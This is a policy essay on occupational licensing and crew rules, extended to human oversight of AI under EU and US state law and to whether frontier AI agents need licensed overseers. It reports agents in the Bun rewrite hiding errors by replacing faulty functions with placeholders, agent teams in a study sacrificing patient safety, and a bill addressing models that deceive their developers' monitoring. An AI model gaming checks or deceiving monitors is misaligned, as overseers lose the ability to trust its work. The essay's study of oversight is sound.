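There is less evidence that licensing improves quality. A White House report in 2015 reviewed 12 studies of stricter licensing and found better quality in only two. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that a routine child check-up cost between 3 and 16 per cent more in states that didn't let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's supervision, with no detectable difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. However, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7 per cent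 when American states began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. Licensing probably does most good where unlicensed workers are badly trained and mistakes kill people. Those conditions describe the jobs in this report better than they describe most licensed work, such as hairdressing.

These studies all compare licensed people with unlicensed people, so they don't show whether a licensed person does better than a machine. A minimum-crew rule also has a different economic effect from a licence, because it guarantees that the job exists, while a licence raises pay by limiting who can do the job. If a machine could do a conductor's work for $60,000 a year and there were no crew rule, a union that pushed pay far above that would put its members' jobs at risk. A crew rule removes that limit on pay because the railway has to keep the conductor.

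### Full-crew laws and their repeal

American states were setting minimum train crews a century before Lac-Mégantic. An Arkansas law of 1907 required most long freight trains to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Brakemen had once climbed along the roofs of moving cars to turn the brakes by hand, and air brakes were making that unnecessary. The law still required the full crew, "regardless of any modern equipment of automatic couplers and air brakes".

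The fireman's job disappeared more completely. He had shovelled coal on steam locomotives, and diesels didn't need any. The unions said he still served as a second lookout and could take over if the engineer collapsed. The railroads called his job featherbedding, meaning pay for unnecessary work. In 1963, Congress sent the dispute to arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels, largely by not replacing men who left.

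Some state laws still kept railroads from cutting crews. Voters repealed or overrode them in California in 1964, Washington in 1966 and Arkansas in 1972, and New York's legislature repealed its law in 1966. In 1981, Congress barred states from setting crew sizes on Conrail, a railroad that the federal government owned and was losing money on.

These laws ended by repeal. A federal trial court found that the Arkansas requirements had no substantial effect on safety, but the Supreme Court upheld them in 1968 because it thought a legislature should weigh conflicting evidence of that kind. The repeals don't prove that the extra men were useless, because the railroads paid for much of the campaigning and had as much money at stake as the unions. The history does show that a crew rule can outlast the work that justified it by decades, particularly if nobody writes down why each crew member is needed.

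### What the workers know

Safety claims made by unions deserve consideration, because workers may be the only organised group that both sees the hazards and has a reason to talk about them. Passengers and people who live beside a railway are scattered and rarely know what goes on in the cab. Managers know more but may not want to disclose it.

There is good evidence that this matters in mining. Alison Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States and found that unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. Those injuries were to the miners themselves, and a union has less reason to protect strangers. But pilots and train crews are usually among the first to be hurt in an accident, so their unions also have a reason to prevent one.

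Unions have also supported machines that reduced the need for their members. The railway brotherhoods campaigned for the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers and train brakes, because coupling cars by hand was killing and maiming their members. The Arkansas legislature later told railroads to ignore these devices when deciding how many brakemen they needed.

A sensible regulator would judge workers' reports of a hazard separately from the remedy they propose. If pilots report that they would hesitate to wake a sleeping captain, the regulator should take it seriously, since hardly anyone else could know. It should be more sceptical of their view that the only answer is a second pilot who stays awake. The same applies to robotaxis in Boston, where a Teamsters leader described driverless vehicles as a threat to both public safety and drivers' livelihoods, according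 to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Teamsters, Labor United Against Waymo Demand Passage of Robotaxi Ordinance in Boston*. The ordinance the union wanted would at least commission a study first.

### Four tests of motive

Nobody can read a legislator's mind, but the wording and history of a rule give some clues.

One test of a staffing rule is whether it names a function or only a headcount. New York City's building code still requires a competent operator in every lift that rises more than one storey, "with the exception of automatic operation elevators", so the requirement lapses when a machine takes over the function. The Arkansas law specified only a headcount, so its requirement remained even if a machine took over the work.

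*Does it allow an equivalence test?* People who care only about safety should accept equally safe alternatives.

*Who asked for it?* A rule that came from accident investigators is less suspect than one that came from the people it employs.

If a rule were meant only to protect jobs, regulators would have little reason to impose medical examinations, retesting and the threat of dismissal on the people who hold them.

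| Test | Two-person trains | Two-pilot airliners | Prescribing by licensed practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a function | No, the second person's duties are open | Partly: it sets a number, but the second pilot must be qualified to fly | Yes, the decision to prescribe |
| Allows an equivalence test | Yes, though the railroads doubt that they could pass it | No | Not generally, though Utah's pilots come close |
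| Who wanted it | Mainly the unions | Regulators, with strong support from pilots' unions | Doctors, historically |
| Binds the occupation | Weakly, since the second person may have little training | Strongly, down to compulsory retirement at 65 | Strongly, through discipline and lawsuits |

The train rule looks the most like job protection, but it is the only one of the three with a formal process for granting exemptions. If the railroad regulator approves a well-supported petition, that will count heavily in the rule's favour, but if it refuses every one, the equivalence test has no practical effect.

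The airline rule has passed one test that is not in the table. In the late 1970s, American pilots' unions argued that new airliners needed a third crew member. A presidential task force reported in 1981 that a crew of two was enough, and the main union accepted the result. Airliners kept getting safer. Because an independent inquiry chose two over three, it is harder to believe that the present number exists only to protect jobs. The unions' warnings about smaller crews have also been wrong before.

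The restriction on who can prescribe does well on function and discipline. But the nurse practitioner study suggests that part of it protects doctors' incomes, so the same rule can protect both patients and doctors.

If a rule requires a human however strong the evidence that automation is safe, the tests can't show whether it protects jobs or reflects the public's wish to have a person there. A regulator could find out by explaining the evidence to the people affected and asking them, independently of the workers' representatives, whether they still want a human. Flint's residents would probably have said yes.

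If the purpose of requiring a human is to protect jobs, there are cheaper ways to protect workers than keeping the post permanently. Paying each of those 10,000 conductors $300,000 to leave would cost $3 billion once, while their wages would cost that much every three years. A railroad that expects to save the wages could afford to fund the buyouts itself.

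## What AI law now asks of human overseers

Most of the rules described so far apply to a particular job, and lawmakers often wrote them before anyone could automate it. The European Union and three American states have now passed laws about AI itself. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assign people to oversee certain systems, but does not require those people to hold a licence. The state laws cover the companies that build the most powerful models and do not require anyone to watch a model while it runs.

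### Which systems need an overseer in the EU

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recognising faces, ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider (the company that develops it) gives it. An AI agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the same model writing software generally is not, even if it works unsupervised for days.

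The oversight rules do not apply directly to aircraft, trains or cars. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the separate laws for those products will include corresponding requirements "in due course". Aviation law therefore still governs how many pilots an airliner must have.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is about design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

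- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The overseer needs the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue that a particular system needs less.

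The list covers much of what a good checker needs, especially the authority to stop a decision. But it sets no target for the share of errors an overseer should catch, no minimum time per decision, and no requirement to practise without the machine. Requiring awareness of automation bias may achieve little, since faulty advice seems to have misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. The stop button is more useful, provided the system has a safe state to stop in.

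### Who may be an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because overseers must have authority, a company that forbade them to override the software would be breaking the rule. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

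The EU AI Act does not require overseers to pass an examination, hold a licence or appear on a register. The deployer decides who is competent, and no regulator can disqualify an individual. The Act also does not set a number of overseers per system or limit how many systems one person may watch. Laws for particular jobs may still require a qualified person, as several on medical AI and driverless cars do, and Article 26 leaves those laws in force.

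The Digital Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies once had to ensure that employees who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The stricter duty to give overseers the necessary competence remains, but it is hard to enforce without a test of competence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

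Dividing the work of oversight between provider and deployer could create the same gap that Elish found between certified autopilots and licensed pilots. A provider could supply a good stop button and a deployer could assign a capable person, without either testing whether that person notices faults in time to press it.

Authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The Act sets no penalty for an employee who oversees a system carelessly. The overseer is therefore less likely to absorb liability for the system's failures, at least under this law, but also lacks the personal stake that a licence would create.

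### Two people to confirm a match

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a minimum-crew rule covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

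A second person helps more when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 per cent. But if the same lookalikes fool both of them, both will accept 20 per cent and the second check adds nothing. The true figure is probably in between, and it will be closer to 20 per cent if the second person already knows what the first decided.

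Requiring two confirmations also blocks some correct matches. If each person independently rejects 10 per cent of true matches, the pair will reject 19 per cent. The requirement makes sense where acting on a false match would do much more harm than missing a true one.

Police work is probably the clearest example of such a case, since a false match could lead to an arrest. Yet the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate. When police search recordings for a suspect, they still generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

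### A late start and little guidance

None of these oversight duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

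A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch before that date.

Companies still have little official help in deciding what effective oversight is. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers it, but in July 2026 EU lawmakers were still citing late standards as a reason for delay. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines cover transparency and which systems are high-risk. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further by explaining Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, but it does not bind the rest of the EU.

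### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

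A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it normally sends the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

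The table is based on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
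| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Signature the law requires | None | None | Lead auditor's |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

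*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules make the auditor more independent than a Qualified Person, whom the manufacturer may employ. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the lead auditor signs the report.

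However, the lead auditor and the Qualified Person certify quite different things. The audit examines whether the company has substantially complied with its publication, framework and other duties under the Act, but it does not have to establish that any model is safe. It takes place once a year, and the company can release a model without the auditor's signature, so an auditor could find a serious breach months after millions of people had started using the product. The audit firm must have demonstrated competence, but its lead auditor does not need a licence.

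In New York and Illinois, a large developer must also give the state the names of three contacts. The main contact is responsible for receiving the government's questions, not for safety. The state agencies design the disclosure forms and could perhaps ask an executive to sign one. New York's new AI office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

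None of the three laws fines an executive or employee for the company's violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main fines, and these are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a smaller share for the rest. Boeing paid a similar share of its revenue as a criminal penalty over the 737 MAX.

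California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the employee monthly updates on the company's response. These rules make reporting less risky for employees but do not let them stop a release. New York's Act has no equivalent section.

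### Documents instead of an operator on duty

These state laws regulate the developer and its documentation. They do not require anyone to be present while a frontier AI agent works, to approve its actions or to be able to stop it. They mention human oversight mainly in their definitions of catastrophic risk, where a lack of oversight is one factor that can bring a cyberattack or crime by a model within the definition. None of them defines "meaningful" oversight, so a company might argue after an incident that an employee who glanced at a screen was providing it.

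A developer can nevertheless create a duty of human oversight for itself, because the laws make it a violation to break one's own framework. If a company's framework says that an engineer must approve certain actions by its agents, and the company lets the agents act without approval, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the company can withdraw the promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can also reduce its risk of a violation by promising less oversight in the first place.

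### What the United States and China agreed

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, whose countries have the most powerful AI, met in Lima in November 2024. The White House wrote afterward that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also called for carefully weighing the risks of military AI and developing the technology prudently and responsibly.

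That statement does not cover other military decisions, and even a broader promise of human involvement could mean little. An officer who approves a list of targets compiled by software is involved in the decision, but may lack the time or information to question the list. The White House statement does not specify who the human should be or what training they need, and neither country can enforce it in court.

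### How the duties compare with licensing

Each of the four forms of licensed-human rule has a rough counterpart in AI law:

| Form of rule | Nearest duty in AI law | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum crew | Two people confirm a biometric match in the EU | Covers one kind of decision, with exceptions for police and border control |
| Individual operating licence | EU overseers need competence and training | The employer decides who qualifies |
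| Supervision by a licensed person | EU deployers assign people to oversee high-risk systems | The supervisor needs no licence and may watch any number of systems |
| Signature | The lead auditor signs the Illinois audit | The company can release a model without it |

Because AI overseers don't need a licence, an overseer dismissed for ignoring obvious faults can do the same job at another company the next day, and the new employer has no register to check. An overseer who wants to stop a profitable system is also in a weaker position than a pilot or a pharmacist, because the employer can give the job to anyone it considers competent.

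## Should frontier AI agents have licensed humans?

A frontier AI agent uses one of the most capable AI models to carry out long tasks by taking actions itself, such as writing and running programs. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws let people without a licence oversee one. Whether that should change depends on what the agent is doing. It may be taking over a job that the law reserves for a licensed person, such as prescribing, or doing work that anyone is allowed to do, such as programming. In the second case, the only reason to want a licensed human is the agent's power.

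### An agent in a licensed person's job

If a job already requires a licence, its regulator can decide whether an AI agent doing that job needs a licensed human. A bad prescription harms a patient in the same way whether a frontier agent or a much simpler program wrote it. The FDA evaluated software that reads retinal photographs based on a trial of that exact task, and regulators could evaluate an agent the same way.

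A profession's own examination would be a weaker test of an AI agent than of a person. A medical examination samples a small part of a doctor's work. This is enough for people because someone who can answer hard questions about drugs can almost always do the simpler things that the examination leaves out, such as noticing that a patient is confused. An AI model may be excellent at the hard questions but unreliable at the simpler things.

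The same agent can also advise on a drug, draft a lease and check the load on a beam within an hour, though a different board licenses people for each task. A user may not notice when a conversation moves from general information into licensed work. The company that deploys the agent is best placed to keep it within the uses that regulators have approved.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Programming needs no licence, and agents now do some of their largest jobs in it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used them to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, and up to 64 agents working at a time finished the translation in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner had some reason to present it favourably, because he works for Anthropic, which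 bought Bun in 2025 and makes the Claude models that did the translation.

One person could not have read the whole translation during the project. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours, or 3,200 lines a day. This is probably generous, because few people can read code attentively all day. Reading the original program at that rate would have taken about 15 reviewers, each working every day of the project, to cover about 48,700 lines a day. The translation was longer. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 91,750 a day, which would have taken about 29 reviewers. A single reviewer would have read 3.5 per cent of it by the end of the project.

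Approving each step would have been no easier. In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets of changes, one about every five seconds.

Sumner relied on other checks. Two more agents reviewed each change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the same double review. Bun also had an existing test suite that made more than a million checks and worked on both versions because it was written in a third language.

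Sumner spent most of his time watching for signs that the process was going wrong. Early on, the agents ran commands that undid one another's unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. Later they got rid of error messages by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He also read much of the code and merged the new version only after every test had passed.

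The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. A licensed reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed them.

Bun was a favourable case because the old program defined correct behaviour and stayed available until the new one was ready. An agent that designs a drug trial has neither advantage. But the project suggests that skilled people can help even when they can't read all of the work. Much of Sumner's skill was knowledge of Bun, which an exam for a general licence to operate agents would not have tested.

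### Where agents differ from aircraft and reactors

The number of copies matters as much as the speed. A pilot flies one aircraft, but a single model may run as thousands of agents that share its flaws. If a flaw affects one task in 10,000 and the agents do a million tasks a day, there will be about 100 failures a day, spread among so many human overseers that each might dismiss the one they saw as a one-off. Testing the model on 30,000 tasks before release would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and fixing the flaw then would fix it in every copy.

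Testing works less well if the model behaves differently once it is in use. Reactor and aircraft regulators have never had to plan for a machine that deceives the people monitoring it. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would count it as a critical safety incident if a model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

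A licensing exam for the people who oversee frontier AI agents would be hard to write because the agents do whatever their users ask, so nobody can list the events those people must rehearse. The nuclear regulator can write such a list for reactor operators because a reactor does one thing.

Agents also have no agreed safe state. A train can usually stop, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave both the old and the new system unusable. It also cannot take back a payment or an email. A company can create a safe state for some tasks, for example by having the agent prepare all its changes on a copy and apply them together at the end.

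Finally, the overseer may not understand the work. A captain can judge a first officer's landing approach because the captain has flown hundreds of them. When an agent is better than its overseer at the task, the overseer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as Bun's tests, and that isn't always available.

### Three ways to require a licence

A law could license the person who watches the agent, a person who signs for important decisions about it, or a company.

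| | Licensed operator | Licensed signatory | Licensed or insured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the licence | The person who watches the agent or approves its actions | A named person at the developer, at the business using the agent, or at an outside evaluator | The developer, or a firm that checks developers |
| What an examination could test | Spotting and stopping faults in simulated runs | Judging test results, security and risk assessments | The company's methods, staff, security and finances |
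| What the holder could refuse | One action, or the rest of a run | Training, internal use, release or a dangerous application | A checking firm could withhold its approval, but no individual has a personal right to refuse |
| Purposes it serves best | Error-catching in slow work, and tacit knowledge | Accountability, and error-catching before harm occurs | Accountability, including compensation |

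All three could add some legitimacy if the public knew who held the licence and trusted the body that issued it. An operator licence would also protect jobs by guaranteeing work for licence holders.

### A licensed operator

The closest existing model is Germany's technical supervisor for driverless cars, who decides only when the car sends a request. An operator licence for agents could work similarly. It makes most sense where an agent acts slowly on something dangerous, such as a chemical plant, and a person has the time to follow each step and the training to object. Many of these jobs already require qualified people, so the new licence might add little.

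When an agent works quickly, an operator who must approve every action would have the authority to stop it but too little time to judge each decision. The operator would become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over, and a licence would make this worse by giving investigators a registered person to punish. If the agent is usually right, even a few wrong overrides can also do more harm than the operator prevents by catching errors. Pausing the agent does less damage than overriding it, so licensing exams should test whether operators know when to pause.

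Past attempts to license software engineers are discouraging. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing them around 2000 because it thought knowledge of software engineering was too immature for a licence to improve quality. American states introduced a professional engineering examination in software in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the organisers dropped it in 2019. Few employers required the licence, so the low number does not show that the examination was bad. But the society's objection is stronger for AI agents, because experience with one model may be out of date when the next is released.

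The cost of licensed operators could keep small companies out. Suppose the law had required one operator for every eight of Sumner's 64 agents. Keeping eight operators on duty around the clock takes about 40 employees, who at $100,000 a year each would have cost about $120,000 over the 11 days. Sumner put the cost of the computing at about $165,000. A large company could absorb the addition, but a small one might have to give up the project.

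### A licensed signatory

A signatory would make fewer decisions and have more time for each. The law could require a signature before a company starts a large training run, uses a new model internally, releases it, or lets a customer use it for something dangerous. Requiring a signature only before release could be too late, because the company's staff may have used the model for months by then.

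In 2024 California's legislature came fairly close to requiring licensed humans for frontier AI when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models send the state a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Signatories would have qualified by their position, without having to pass an exam. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed making AI engineering a profession, in which engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products.

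A signatory who can see all the evidence may still be unable to judge whether a frontier model is safe, because experts disagree about what the evidence means. The European pharmacist who certifies a batch of tablets can compare it with a registered specification, but no such specification exists for a safe frontier model.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also by METR, drew on extensive private data, but much of the data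 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

If people with that much access cannot agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, an examination cannot test whether a signatory would judge it correctly. Punishing someone for a reasonable judgement that turned out badly would then be unfair and would discourage good people from taking the job. A more workable signature could certify only that the company ran the tests it promised, reported the failures and kept nothing relevant from its reviewers. The release after an aircraft repair is similarly narrow. However, the public might mistake a narrow signature for a guarantee of safety.

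### Access without authority

METR's reviews also show that an outside signatory would need both access to a company's evidence and the freedom to publish its findings. METR did not have both in either review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models acting against their developers' intentions was low, but METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. In November METR had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been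 redacted.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. METR's later willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence, but METR still had no authority to stop anything.

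Strict independence rules would have a drawback too, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those work at the developers or have friends who do. A licensing board might have to choose between independent examiners and expert ones. Banking and aviation regulators hire from the industries they supervise, and they limit conflicts of interest with waiting periods and bans on holding shares.

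Good reviews also take time. METR published its reviews 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models they assessed. METR had no deadline, and part of the delay came before it started, so a standing team inside the company could probably be faster. But a signatory with a week to decide would have to rely heavily on the company's own account.

### What happened when one agent had to answer for safety

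Naming one responsible party can help even when nobody has a licence to lose. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of nine, with one manager and eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

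The teams sacrificed patients' safety more than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests on a single agent.

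Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with power to change any file, worked well on three of the models but unevenly on the other two. The most reliable remedy they tried combined this safety lead with written safety requirements.

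Judging by the agents' records, teams did worse because they were less likely than single agents to test the complete software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task. Similarly, each firm involved in the Kansas City walkways assumed that the other had done the calculation.

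This study is decent evidence for giving one party both the responsibility and the power to act on it, but much weaker evidence for licensing humans. The lead was another AI agent with no career at stake, so fear of punishment explains none of the improvement. No humans took part, the tasks forced a conflict between goals, and all five models came from Anthropic. But the study does suggest a way to deal with the problem of speed. An agent could check the whole system as the work goes on, and a human signatory could be accountable for whether that arrangement had been tested.

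### A licensed or insured company

Company licensing has had the most prominent supporters. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of those that broke safety standards. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei complained in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI advances far faster than political institutions can respond.

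Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a model's deployment, while OpenAI's proposal from the same period would not let the evaluator block it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to work does not exist yet.

Obernolte's bill would license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and handling of risks. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods and its assessors' technical qualifications for approval. Individual assessors would not need their own licences.

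The U.S. House of Representatives bill also deals sensibly with scapegoating. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. But the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A law on individual signatories could include the same defence.

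Insurance could support a company licence. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for compulsory liability insurance and for punitive damages that reflect catastrophes a company risked but narrowly avoided. Insurers have little experience with such events, so they would struggle to set a fair price. They had the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s, and the US responded with a pool. Each plant buys its own cover, and all must contribute if one has an accident that exceeds it. The pool now provides about $16 billion. A pool of AI developers would be small, but each member would have a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

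If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, revoking the company's licence later won't recall the copies people already have. The decision to publish such a model is therefore a strong candidate for requiring a licensed person's signature beforehand.

The usual objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $5 billion and 10 per cent for one with $100 million. Obernolte's bill reduces the problem by applying its verification rules only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. But a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would escape verification.

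### Amodei's November plan and its critics

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the argument moves from testing finished models to controlling how fast developers build new ones. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarises them:

- Developers would assess risks when a frontier model starts training or internal use, not only at release.
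- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

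This is effectively a company licence, and its power to block training goes beyond what any American state requires. It does not give a named individual the right to refuse.

The waiting period would give human reviewers time, which licensing alone cannot. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Amodei says even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that the company may lengthen its 14-day wait. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security.

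Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short and wants development to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself, in which case Anthropic's wait would add 84 days and the longer wait, of up to 90 days per model, would add about 12 to 18 months. Even 90 days is less than METR took to publish its reviews, so the wait would improve safety only if evaluators were already inside the company when it began.

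Others object to who is proposing the rules. When Amodei published the first part of the plan in September, Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

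As with the unions' safety claims, self-interest is a reason to examine who pays and who is exempt, but it does not make the proposal wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. According to Parekh, Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

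### Borrowing the reactor test

Lawmakers could also borrow from section 53.800, under which a reactor's operators face stricter licensing if its safety depends on human action. For agents, the equivalent test would be whether the company's own safety case relies on a person. If a company argues that its agent is safe because a person will notice trouble and stop it, lawmakers could require the company to prove that the person can, for example by testing the overseer on planted faults, at the real speed and with the real number of agents. If the safety case does not rely on anyone, a licensed operator would add little.

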